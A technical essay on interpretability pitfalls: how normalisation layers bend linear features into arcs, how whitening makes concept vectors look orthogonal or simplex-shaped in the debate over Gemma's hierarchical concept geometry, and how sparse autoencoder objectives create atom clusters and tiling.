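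Step 1 averages the coordinates of a single activation. The mean activation μ in the previous section was an average over many inputs, so LayerNorm doesn't generally remove the shared offset.

After step 2, every activation lies on a sphere of radius √d, which is about 28 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small. (Standard implementations add 0.00001 to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, which puts the points very slightly inside the sphere.) The gain then stretches the sphere by a different factor along each coordinate axis, making it an ellipsoid, and the shift moves the ellipsoid's centre away from the origin. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shape remains a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute size. The outputs of a trained normalisation layer therefore lie on an ellipsoid by default, which is relevant to a conjecture about ellipsoids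 in the vision model DINOv2.

RMSNorm skips step 1, subtracting the mean, and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates instead of their standard deviation. It usually has no shift either. In practice the two layers do much the same thing. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through five language models with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. In both groups the activations had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean would change little. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) points out that LayerNorm's outputs still lose one dimension, while RMSNorm's lie on a sphere that spans the whole space. Losing one dimension out of several hundred is unlikely to affect a plot.

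Only the division in step 2 can bend a line, because the other steps all map straight lines to straight lines. The division leaves a vector's direction unchanged, so it can't alter the cosine between two activations or produce blocks in a matrix of uncentred cosines. It does change distances, covariances, principal components and the cosines computed after subtracting a mean.

### From a straight line to an arc

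Let μ be the part of an activation that stays fixed, and let u be a direction of length one at right angles to μ. A linear feature with strength t gives the activation μ + t·u, which traces a straight line as t changes. By Pythagoras, its length is √(|μ|² + t²). Dividing by this length (and ignoring the constant √d) gives

y = (μ + t·u) / √(|μ|² + t²)

If θ is the angle between the activation and μ, then θ = arctan(t/|μ|). The rescaled vector y has coordinates cos θ along μ and sin θ along u, so it lies on a circle of radius one.

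Suppose |μ| = 1 and t runs from −1 to 1. Normalisation moves the ends of the line to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the middle at (1, 0). The line becomes a quarter-circle arc from −45° to 45°.

Before the rescaling, the coordinate along μ is always 1, and PCA finds a single component. Afterwards, this coordinate falls off on both sides of t = 0, roughly as 1 − t²/2, so PCA finds a second component that is approximately a quadratic function of the first. If t is uniformly distributed, the second component explains only about 4% of the variance, but plotting software often stretches both axes to fill the frame, which can make the curve look like a deep arch.

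θ stays between −90° and 90° however large t becomes, so one linear feature can cover almost half a circle but can never close into a ring. If u is not at right angles to μ, the same formula holds with the line's closest point to the origin in place of μ. If the line passes through the origin, rescaling collapses it to two points, one for all positive strengths and one for all negative strengths, so a feature with many degrees of intensity would look like two tight clusters.

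Zhang and colleagues use the same arctangent in a proposal for a new kind of transformer. They remove the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the current activation, add the rest to the activation, and rescale the result to the activation's original length. For a small update, the result differs from ordinary addition mainly by a pull towards the origin that grows with the square of the update's length. This pull is the quadratic component in the PCA example.

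### How large the bend is

The size of the bend depends on the feature's strength relative to the rest of the vector. The table assumes t is uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero.

| Greatest strength of the feature, relative to the rest of the vector | Angle of the arc | Fall in the coordinate along μ at the ends | Second component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.7° | 0.125% | 0.02% |
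| 0.1 | 11° | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 0.3 | 33° | 4% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 90° | 29% | 4% |

A feature that supplies 5% of a vector's length bends by about 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, or 0.13% of that length. This is 2.5% of the feature's own size, and ordinary variation between inputs would probably hide it. If a vector consists of 400 independent features of equal strength, each one typically supplies 1/√400 = 5% of the length.

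A shared offset makes these bends smaller because it lengthens the vector without adding to the feature. In the base Gemma-3 1B, the offset is about 18 times as long as a typical deviation, so a single feature that made up the whole deviation would bend by (1/18)²/2, or about 0.15%. The exceptions are outlier dimensions and other features that both supply much of the vector's length and vary from input to input.

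Rescaling has a second effect that can be larger than the bend. It divides every feature by the length of the whole vector, so a feature of fixed strength comes out smaller when the vector is longer. If all the vectors at a layer had the same length, this would be division by a constant. Findings conflict on how close real networks come to that. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds little variation in length within each layer of seven models, using 40 prompts per model. Gupta and colleagues report large standard deviations in length across a million tokens of Wikipedia text.

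The choice of tokens could explain much of this disagreement, since a few very large first-token activations can inflate a standard deviation. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, left out the token at the start of each sequence and weighted the others by how much attention they received. In a small transformer they trained on addition problems, 90% of vector lengths were within 20% of the median. A vector 20% longer than the median gives readings 17% lower. This drop is far larger than a 0.13% bend, but unless length changes with the feature, such differences mostly scatter points around a line instead of curving it.

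### How two independent features become a circle

Two linear features can produce the full ring that one cannot. Suppose an activation is a·u + b·v, where u and v are at right angles and the vector contains nothing else. If a and b are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, the raw activations form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Rescaling moves each point along its own ray until it is at distance one from the origin. The result is an evenly filled circle, although neither feature is cyclic. (If a and b can never be negative, only a quarter of the circle appears.)

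Any component of the activations outside the plane weakens this effect. Suppose every activation also has an offset of length h at right angles to the plane, and take three points at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from the centre of the plane. With h = 0.3, rescaling changes these distances to 0.86, 0.96 and 0.99, which looks much like a ring. With h = 3, they become 0.16, 0.32 and 0.55, and the cloud stays filled. A large shared offset therefore protects against false rings, even though it makes cosine similarities misleading.

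An analyst can remove that protection without noticing. Subtracting the mean activation, keeping two principal components and rescaling the result to length one puts any dataset on a perfect circle. Keeping ten components is safer, but the effect is still noticeable because each of ten equally strong features has a magnitude about 32% of the total length.

The same operation can cause a statistical test for non-linear features to count two ordinary features as one irreducible feature. The raw cloud is reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition because a and b are independent. Rescaling makes a and b dependent and turns the cloud into an evenly filled circle, the standard example of an irreducible feature.

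This dependence also shrinks quickly as more features share the vector. Suppose k independent features of equal strength, all normally distributed around zero, make up the whole activation. After rescaling, their squares add up to a constant, so when one goes up the others must go down on average. Any two squares therefore have a correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two features, −0.11 for ten and −0.0025 for 400. A test of irreducibility is thus most at risk when the analyst reduces the data to a few dimensions and then rescales them.

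### Which activations contain the bend

Two papers can study the same layer of the same model but analyse different vectors, depending on whether they take them before or after normalisation. Most current language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, are pre-norm models. They normalise a copy of the residual stream before each attention layer or MLP, so the vectors in the stream itself keep their original lengths. Older post-norm models such as BERT normalise the stream itself after each addition, so the next layer receives a stream that already contains any bend.

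This leaves four kinds of vector that an analyst might plot:

- The unnormalised residual stream of a pre-norm model, where a linear feature can still be straight.
- The input to an attention layer or MLP, which contains the bend together with that layer's gain and shift.
- The output of the final normalisation, which the model uses to predict the next token. If a software package returns this vector for the last layer but the raw stream for all the others, a curve may seem to appear suddenly at the end of the network.
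- Vectors that the analyst has rescaled to length one, perhaps before clustering them or training an SAE. These can be bent even if the network never computes them.

Normalisation can also bend features in the raw stream to some extent. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes how each normalised vector has an unnormalised counterpart in the stream. An attention layer calculates its update from the normalised vector and adds the result to the unnormalised one. What a head copies from each token is a linear function of that token's normalised vector, so a bend can pass into the stream and on to later layers. A curve in the raw stream at layer 20 could therefore come from a normalisation at layer 5.

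### Tests for a bend caused by rescaling

The most direct test is to repeat the analysis on the vectors immediately before and after the normalisation layer. If the curve appears only afterwards, the layer produced it. A curve already present beforehand has another source, possibly an earlier normalisation layer.

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind in GPT-2. Its probe maps activations linearly into 64 dimensions and is trained so that squared distances between words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and gain are linear, so the probe can absorb them, and the shift cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. Any difference in the results must come from dividing each vector by its own σ.

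At the best layer, the probe recovered 77.55% of the grammatical links from the raw stream and 77.41% from the normalised vectors. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest layers, where the lengths of the raw vectors grow sharply. This suggests that rescaling does little damage to syntactic information. The result is weaker evidence that rescaling preserves shape, because a probe could recover the same links from slightly curved data.

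Another test checks whether the curvature depends on the length of the activations. Let L be the length of an activation without the feature. In theory, a feature of strength t lowers the coordinate along the offset by a fraction of about t²/(2L²). With t = 2, the fall should be about 2% when L = 10 and 0.5% when L = 20. An analyst can group the inputs by raw length, fit a quadratic curve in t to each group, and regress the fitted curvature on 1/L². The curvature should be proportional to 1/L² if rescaling caused it, but if it is the same in every group, the cause is probably something else.

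A third test tries to straighten the arc. Subtracting the shift and dividing by the gain returns the vectors to the sphere. Each vector is then divided by its coordinate along the offset μ. For the arc derived above, the coordinate along the feature direction becomes sin θ / cos θ = tan θ = t/|μ|, which is the original strength t divided by the constant |μ|. For example, with |μ| = 1 and t = 0.5, the normalised point is (0.894, 0.447), and 0.447/0.894 = 0.5. This is the gnomonic projection used in map-making, which shows every great circle (a circle on the sphere whose centre is the sphere's centre) as a straight line.

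The method works because a line and the origin define a plane. Rescaling only moves points towards or away from the origin, so they stay in that plane, which cuts the sphere in a great circle. The method turns an arc created this way back into a straight line. A smaller circle around the offset can't come from one straight feature, and it survives the test as a ring. If its points are (h, r cos φ, r sin φ) with h and r fixed, dividing by h leaves a circle.

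Dividing by the coordinate along the offset magnifies noise when that coordinate is small and fails when it is zero, so the test is no use for the circle made from two features with no offset. In that case the analyst has to check whether the raw vectors form a ring or a filled cloud. The test also straightens any curve in a plane that contains both the origin and the offset, even one that was curved before the normalisation. A curve that stays bent is therefore good evidence against this explanation, but one that straightens is only consistent with it.

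### Why a bend may still matter to the network

Not every such curve should be dismissed as an artefact, because the attention layers and MLPs in a pre-norm model receive only normalised vectors and so compute with the bent arrangement. An analyst who wants to predict what a layer will do should arguably study that arrangement and treat the raw stream as a storage format.

For many purposes, though, the bend doesn't affect what a later layer can read. Suppose |μ| = 1 and a layer has to detect whether t is greater than 0.5. Weights of −0.5 along μ and 1 along u give t − 0.5 on the raw vector. Rescaling multiplies this by a positive number, so the sign doesn't change and the same weights give the right answer on the normalised vector. But the layer can't read the exact value of t linearly, because the normalisation compresses large values more than small ones.

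Normalisation may also make a network more likely to learn curved features. Menary and colleagues consider an attention head that should respond to one part of an activation, such as a word's position, and ignore another, such as its type. If these parts are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 4, the whole vector has length 5, so the position signal has a strength of 3/5 = 0.6 after normalisation. If the type part disappears, that strength rises to 1. The position signal therefore depends on information the head should ignore. They prove that pre-norm attention avoids this interference only if each part has a fixed length and all the parts are at right angles to one another.

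A two-dimensional part with a fixed length lies on a circle around the origin. If trained networks come close to this arrangement, the raw stream should contain rings that pass the before-and-after test even though the normalisation produced their shape. The evidence so far is indirect. The narrow spread of lengths in the addition model fits the theory, and a version that normalised after the attention weights instead of before them had a much wider spread. However, Menary and colleagues did not directly observe separate spheres, and the two versions were more alike in one of the variations they tried.

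A network could also use the bend that would mislead an analyst to compute something. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks made only of linear layers and LayerNorm, with no activation functions. One of their examples is the XOR problem, in which no straight line separates the first class, (0, 0) and (1, 1), from the second, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their solution rotates the points by 45° and moves them all to height 0.5, which puts the first class at (0, 0.5) and the second at (±0.71, 0.5). Rescaling each point to length one then raises the first class to height 1 and the second only to 0.58, so a threshold on height separates them.

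Ni and colleagues generalise this to any set of m distinct points with any labels. They prove that a network with three neurons per layer can classify all the points correctly if it has enough LayerNorm layers, and that the number it needs grows at most in proportion to m. Their proof repeatedly shifts two points with the same label to −45° and 45°, where rescaling gives them equal heights and the next linear layer can merge them. They also prove that a network of this width with L LayerNorm layers has a VC dimension of at least L + 2. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which some arrangement allows the network to fit every possible labelling.)

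They then tested wider networks, with 256 neurons per layer, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A linear classifier reached 18.5% accuracy on the training set, while a network with linear layers and LayerNorm reached 55.9%. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many inputs instead of rescaling each vector separately, did not beat the linear classifier.

These results show that LayerNorm *can* add substantial non-linearity, but not that it does so in trained language models. Ni and colleagues call their capacity bounds very loose. Their proof also depends on the 90° arc in the last row of the table, and uses linear layers to move the points into position before each rescaling. In a pre-norm transformer, the normalisation acts directly on the residual stream, so earlier layers would have to create that arrangement in the stream. A feature that supplies 5% of the vector's length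 is far from that arrangement. The transformer's MLPs can also compute non-linear functions without relying on the bend.

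## Why whitened, high-dimensional vectors look orthogonal and form polytopes

Whitening transforms a set of vectors together, whereas a normalisation layer rescales each activation separately. It subtracts the set's mean, divides each principal component by its standard deviation and rotates back to the original axes, which leaves a variance of one in every direction. For example, the points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form a long rhombus, with a standard deviation of 2 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. Whitening halves the longer diagonal, which turns the rhombus into a square. Any other rhombus would become a square of the same size. Whitening effectively removes shared offsets and outlier dimensions, but it can also create regular shapes that weren't in the data.

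### The claim about Gemma

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of Gemma-2B, a Google language model. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation, which has 2,048 coordinates, with an output vector (or unembedding) for each of 256,000 tokens. Tokens with larger dot products get higher probabilities. Any invertible linear map can be applied to the output vectors without changing these dot products, as long as a compensating map is applied to the activations. For example, we could double every output vector and halve every activation. The analyst therefore has to choose which output vectors count as orthogonal, because the model's predictions don't determine it.

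Park and colleagues call two concepts "causally separable" if they can vary independently of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They choose a map that makes such concepts orthogonal, and call the resulting dot product the causal inner product. They estimate the map by whitening the output vectors over the whole vocabulary.

They then define a vector for each concept. Moving an activation along the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats, so every animal word must extend equally far along it and all other words should sit at zero. The length of the vector is the distance the animal words reach. From this definition they prove several relations, including:

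- "Animal" is orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal". The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a refinement at right angles to it.
- "Animal" is orthogonal to "bird" minus "mammal", the difference between two of its children.

They represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, as a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the vectors of those values. They prove that this polytope is a simplex (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if the values are mutually exclusive and the model can set their probabilities freely.

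To test the relations, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They estimated a vector for each category by linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds a direction along which the category's words lie close together and far from other words. The cosine between a parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy. Llama-3-8B gave similar results. When they centred Gemma's output vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

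They also report an intervention in which adding the plant-to-animal vector to an activation raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. Whatever text the model has read, each change equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two output vectors, so the intervention measures the same geometry again rather than providing independent evidence. The changes for the reptile and mammal pairs also had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual pairs shifted even though the average barely did.

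### How much orthogonality comes for free

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data would give similar results. Their abstract calls the orthogonality and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

High dimension alone makes random directions nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random unit vectors in n dimensions is the sum of n products of coordinates. Each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, so each product is about 1/n, with a random sign. The sum of n such terms is typically about √n × 1/n = 1/√n in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.022 in Gemma's 2,048. In Gemma's case, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043.

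Trained output vectors are not random directions, but whitening forces them to match random ones on average. Suppose that all k tokens have the same length after whitening. Their average squared length is n, because each of the n directions contributes a variance of one, so each has length √n. Since the variance is one along every direction, a token's squared dot products with all k tokens add up to kn. Dividing by n² converts these into squared cosines, which add up to k/n. Leaving out the token's cosine of 1 with itself and averaging over the other k − 1 tokens gives

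average squared cosine = (k − n) / (n(k − 1))

For Gemma, the square root of this is again 0.022. An untrained output matrix would give the same value, so the typical cosine after whitening contains no information about what the model learned.

This result fixes only the average squared cosine, so it leaves more room for related words to stay aligned than the critique suggests. In Gemma, a token's squared cosines with the other tokens add up to about 124. A hundred related words with a cosine of 0.3 would account for only 9 of that total. Whitening can therefore leave related words well aligned, as long as the many unrelated words are nearly orthogonal.

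If k points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and the space has at least k − 1 dimensions, centring and whitening always produce a regular simplex. We can see why by writing the whitened vectors as the rows of a table with k − 1 columns, one for each direction in which the points vary. Centring makes each column add up to zero. Whitening gives each column an average square of one and makes different columns orthogonal. Adding a column of ones makes the table square, and this column is orthogonal to the others because they each add up to zero. All the columns are now orthogonal with squared length k, so the rows must be too.

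The dot product of two different rows is therefore 0. The column of ones contributes 1 to it, so the dot product of the two whitened vectors is −1. The same argument gives each vector a squared length of k − 1. Every pair then has a cosine of exactly

−1/(k − 1)

Whitening makes any triangle equilateral, with pairwise cosines of −0.5. Six points end up with cosines of −0.2, and a thousand with cosines of −0.001. Only the number of points survives from the original arrangement, so whitening 50 concept vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space will produce a regular simplex. Park and colleagues whitened over a vocabulary 125 times larger than the number of dimensions, so this extreme case doesn't apply directly to their results.

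### Made-up categories

Golechha and colleagues reran the published code on word lists for which the theory made no prediction. Emotion words gave much the same plots as animals, and joy looked orthogonal to sadness even though the two are opposites. The plots were also similar for five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and for the animal words with a random, untrained output matrix.

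Their simplest illustration has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal. (The column of ones produces this arrangement from the simplex.) An invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory, "lant", contains only a. Each concept vector is the mean of its category's token vectors, so blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and lant is a. If each token vector has length one, the dot product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and the dot product of blegg with itself is also 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Blegg is therefore orthogonal to lant minus blegg, just as "animal" is to "mammal" minus "animal", even though the invented categories mean nothing.

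The critics wrote the category vector as the sum a + b + c, for which the same calculation gives 1 − 3 = −2 instead of 0. This error doesn't undermine their argument, because the mean has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires. The relation also holds for the centred simplex, where blegg has a dot product of 1 with both lant and itself.

A similar calculation explains why nonsense categories look well separated in plots. Suppose we average the vectors of N random words in n dimensions and project every word onto this mean, scaled so that the mean itself is at 1. The N words land near 1 because each contributed to the mean, while all other words land near 0. Both groups have a spread of about √(N/n), which is 0.22 for a hundred words in 2,048 dimensions. The groups therefore barely overlap, even though the N words have nothing in common beyond being put in the same list.

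Park and colleagues checked their result on words left out of the calculation, which don't have this advantage. They estimated each category vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. The projections were near 1 for the held-out words and near 0 for random words. After they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the projections of the held-out words were also near 0. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that most WordNet categories have a direction that extends to new members.

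The case of joy and sadness is weaker than it first appeared. Park pointed out in an online reply that the plot used the plane of "sadness" and "emotion", without a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, ten times the chance level. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68, so these two were not orthogonal, although the plot had seemed to show that they were.

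Opposite emotions can have a positive cosine because they may share a component as emotions, so a positive cosine doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed. If joy is (1, 0.8) and sadness is (1, −0.8), where the first coordinate stands for emotion in general and they are opposites only in the second, their cosine is also 0.22.

### Why almost any set of points forms a polytope

The polytope result is easier to dismiss, because any finite set of vectors forms a polytope: its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The result is informative only if the shape could have collapsed, for example if one category's vector could have fallen inside the polytope formed by the others.

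In low dimensions this happens often. Of three random points on a line, a given one lies between the other two a third of the time. But three points in ordinary space form a triangle with no thickness, so a fourth random point has no chance of landing on it. Similarly, k corners span at most k − 1 dimensions, so if k is at most 2,048, a random point in 2,048 dimensions will almost surely lie outside the flat region they span.

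Adding more corners does little to make a polytope enclose a typical whitened vector. A point p can lie inside a polytope only if some corner extends at least as far as p in the direction of p. In Gemma's space, a typical whitened vector has length √2048 ≈ 45, while an unrelated vector extends only about 1 along that direction, positive or negative. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the chance that a given corner reaches 45 is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

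Park and colleagues give a functional reason to expect a simplex. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no movement along that line could raise the probability of one without changing the relative probabilities of the other two. That may be true, but random vectors would not lie on one line either, so finding a simplex is no evidence for this explanation. Park replies briefly that the contribution is defining concept vectors with a length, from which polytopes follow, and that words should in theory concentrate at the corners but are slightly dispersed in practice.

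The size of the simplex would be more informative than its existence. The mean of a hundred random whitened vectors has a length of about √(2048/100) ≈ 4.5, because the vectors mostly cancel. If the hundred words had an average pairwise cosine of 0.1, their mean would have a length of about 15. A simplex much larger than its nonsense counterpart would therefore show that the words in each category share something.

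### What nested word lists can explain

Park accepted that the original experiments lacked adequate baselines, and a revised version of the paper added several. One baseline replaces each child's true parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between the parent and child-minus-parent vectors is then far from 0, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't produce the orthogonality.

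Golechha and colleagues' explanation is that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. I think this can account for the orthogonality between "animal" and the difference between two of its children, but not for the parent-child relation, in which c − p is orthogonal to p for a child c and its parent p. If c and p are orthogonal and have equal lengths, then (c − p)·p = −|p|², and the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71. Near-universal orthogonality therefore breaks the parent-child relation, which holds only when c·p = |p|².

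Nested word lists can account for the orthogonality. In another baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the tokens but kept the category lists. A child category might then contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent category those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The cosine between the parent and child-minus-parent vectors was still close to 0. Their derivation of this result is essentially the six-token calculation, so the two sides agree that nesting is enough to produce orthogonality.

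Park and colleagues then broke the nesting by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the shuffled vectors did not, with cosines of around −0.2. This is close to the value predicted for random vectors. Their average dot product between parent and child doesn't change, but the parent's squared length grows by a factor of 1/0.7, because fewer directions cancel in a smaller sample. The dot product is then too small to cancel the squared length, which makes the cosine negative. The table gives the predicted cosines for random vectors, including a stricter test in which the parent and child come from separate halves of the words.

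| Size of the parent's list relative to the child's | Full nested lists | Separate 70% samples | Non-overlapping halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 3 times | 0 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 10 times | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

The split test is good evidence that dimension and shared word lists do not fully explain the real result. The cosines between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird, also support this conclusion. They are substantial in the real data, as they should be if both categories contain an "animal" component, but near zero after shuffling.

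It is harder to say how exact the orthogonality is. If a parent's children divide all its words between them, the parent's mean p is the weighted average of the children's means c, so the weighted average of (c − p)·p is zero for any vectors. Suppose half the animal words are birds, which extend 1.2 along the animal direction, and half are fish, which extend 0.8. Then (c − p)·p is not zero for either group, but their deviations of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel. The test is therefore how close (c − p)·p is to zero for each child. Park and colleagues' plots show individual categories close to 0, which is more than averaging requires.

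The LDA estimate may exaggerate that closeness because it favours directions along which a parent's words all extend equally far. Such a direction is easy to find with 2,048 coordinates and sometimes only 50 words. Separate 70% samples still share many words, so some of this effect could remain. Non-overlapping halves would remove it and would also move the shuffled baseline much further from zero.

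So the orthogonality between parent and child-minus-parent vectors seems to survive the critique, at least approximately, while the simplices are evidence of learned structure only if their size exceeds the chance level. The surviving pattern may also have a simpler cause than the one Park and colleagues propose. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. In their model, the dot product of two word vectors depends only on the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. "Animal" is one step from both "bird" and "fish", so it has the same dot product with each and is orthogonal to their difference. They find the predicted hierarchy in Gemma's output vectors and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from nearby words.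 On this account, the geometry is real but need not have developed because it allows concepts to be manipulated separately.

All of this concerns the output vectors. Park and colleagues' whitening method applies only to the final layer, so they call the geometry of the internal layers an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method can't handle names made of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

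### Whether the whitening directions matter

Whitening uses the principal directions of the data and the variance along each. If the causal inner product reflects meaning, whitening with the true directions should work better than whitening with random directions and the same variances. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) compares the two on a task that transfers a concept's direction from one language to another.

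Their ordinary method finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages and applies it to the concept vector. The whitened method divides out the source language's variances before the rotation and restores the target language's variances after it. They scored each result by its cosine similarity to the concept vector measured directly in the target language. For the matched-spectrum control, they kept the true variances (the spectrum) but replaced the principal directions with random ones.

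Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the true directions beat the ordinary method in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with random directions beat it in 51.0%. The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively. The difference between the results for true and random directions was not significant (p = 0.95).

Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from the variances alone, but neither version had a noticeable benefit, so there was little to attribute to either the variances or the directions. The test may also have used the wrong map. In Park and colleagues' scheme, whitening divides the output vectors by their standard deviations, and the compensating map multiplies activations by those same standard deviations. Acharya and colleagues describe their concept vectors as differences between activations, yet their formula divides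 these vectors as if they were output vectors. They also computed the variances without centring, which mixes in the shared offset.

Another of their results suggests that the principal directions are related to meaning. In four models, the differences between the output vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen" aligned more with the high-variance directions than the differences between random pairs did (p < 0.0001).

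Some tasks do depend on whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE designed to learn hierarchies found no meaningful features in the output vectors unless they were whitened. Training the same SAE on vectors whitened with random directions would be a more sensitive matched-spectrum test, because whitening has a visible benefit here that the control could fail to reproduce.

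## How sparsity constraints produce clusters, subspaces and blocks

Researchers often look for clusters, subspaces and blocks in the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than in the activations. The SAE's training objective favours some arrangements of atoms over others, whatever the network has learned. Analysts then usually group the atoms, sort them and select tokens, and each step can add its own pattern.

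### What the objective rewards

For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the weights f can't be negative and λ sets the price of using them.

Squared error weights strong directions far more heavily than weak ones. Leaving out a feature of strength 10 adds 100 to the error, while leaving out one of strength 1 adds 1. This is why Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed the first principal component so much better than everything else.

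The penalty on the weights can then cause many atoms to include the strong direction. Suppose that, after subtracting the offset b, every activation extends 10 or −10 along a dominant direction u, and also has a component of length 7.1 somewhere in 50 other dimensions. Using one atom for u and another for the rest requires a total weight of 10 + 7.1 = 17.1. A single atom that points in the direction of the activation requires a weight of only about 12.2, by Pythagoras. If the dictionary has enough atoms, the objective is therefore lower when each atom contains a large share of u.

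Two such atoms on the same side of u have a cosine of about 0.67, because 100 of the 150 units of each atom's squared length lie along u. The whole dictionary has a participation ratio of about 2.2 in a 51-dimensional space. An analyst could report two tight clusters of atoms in a nearly two-dimensional subspace, even though the data contain one dominant direction and 50 weak ones.

The example assumes an extreme case, in which the dictionary has an atom for every activation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the objective leads to this case as the dictionary grows, dividing the data into ever finer categories until each ray of data has its own atom. The atoms then have the same arrangement as the activations, including any anisotropy. Dorrell calls the very wide setting unrealistic, so real dictionaries should show this effect only partly.

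### Why atoms tile a curve

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle in two dimensions. Four atoms, one in each direction along two axes, can reconstruct every point exactly, but SAEs with 8 and 24 atoms reached a slightly lower loss by spreading their atoms around the circle, with each atom firing only on its own arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling.

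The saving comes from the sum of the weights. If N atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, and the two nearest atoms reconstruct each point exactly, the weights add up to tan(π/N)/(π/N) on average.

| Atoms | Average sum of weights | Cosine between neighbouring atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Going from 8 to 24 atoms reduces the sum only slightly, because it can't fall below 1, but the dictionary now contains 24 closely aligned atoms arranged in a ring in one plane.

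The data here did contain a circle, but the objective can reward extra atoms without one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that adding directions to a feature's subspace can lower the loss even when the dictionary already has a complete set of axes for it. The earlier activation (3, 3) is an example, since one diagonal atom had a smaller penalty than two atoms along the axes.

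Their proof uses points spread evenly over a sphere, but the same saving needs only activations in which both coordinates are large. Two independent linear features that are often active together would also do. Several aligned atoms in a plane are therefore weak evidence for an irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. (The incentive is much smaller if the two features rarely occur together, because the diagonal atom would then seldom be useful.)

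Dalili and Mahdavi also show that extra atoms can be unavoidable. If a feature fills d dimensions and at most k atoms may be active for it, with k less than d, the number of atoms needed grows at least in proportion to (t/ε)^((d−k)/k), where t is the feature's strength and ε is the allowed error. With one active atom, halving the allowed error doubles this minimum for a two-dimensional feature and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. So a growing cluster of atoms may only mean that the SAE is more accurate.

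Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling could use up most of a dictionary. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features because so many of its atoms tiled a single common curve. This happens when adding atoms to the curve keeps reducing the loss faster than adding atoms for rarer features would. If it happens in real SAEs, the size of a cluster mainly reflects how common its feature is.

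However, their SAEs did not tile a shape whose points lay at varying distances from the origin, between 0.5 and 2. The encoder could be the reason. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that an atom with a ReLU encoder fires on everything beyond a flat boundary. If that boundary is 0.9 from the origin, the atom fires on points within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and on none at radius 0.5, so no single boundary gives a narrow arc at every radius.

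TopK SAEs keep the k atoms with the largest values and set the rest to zero. Hindupur and colleagues describe the resulting regions as wedges, which could stay narrow at every strength, so the reassuring result for ReLU SAEs may not apply to TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues leave open how much real SAEs tile.

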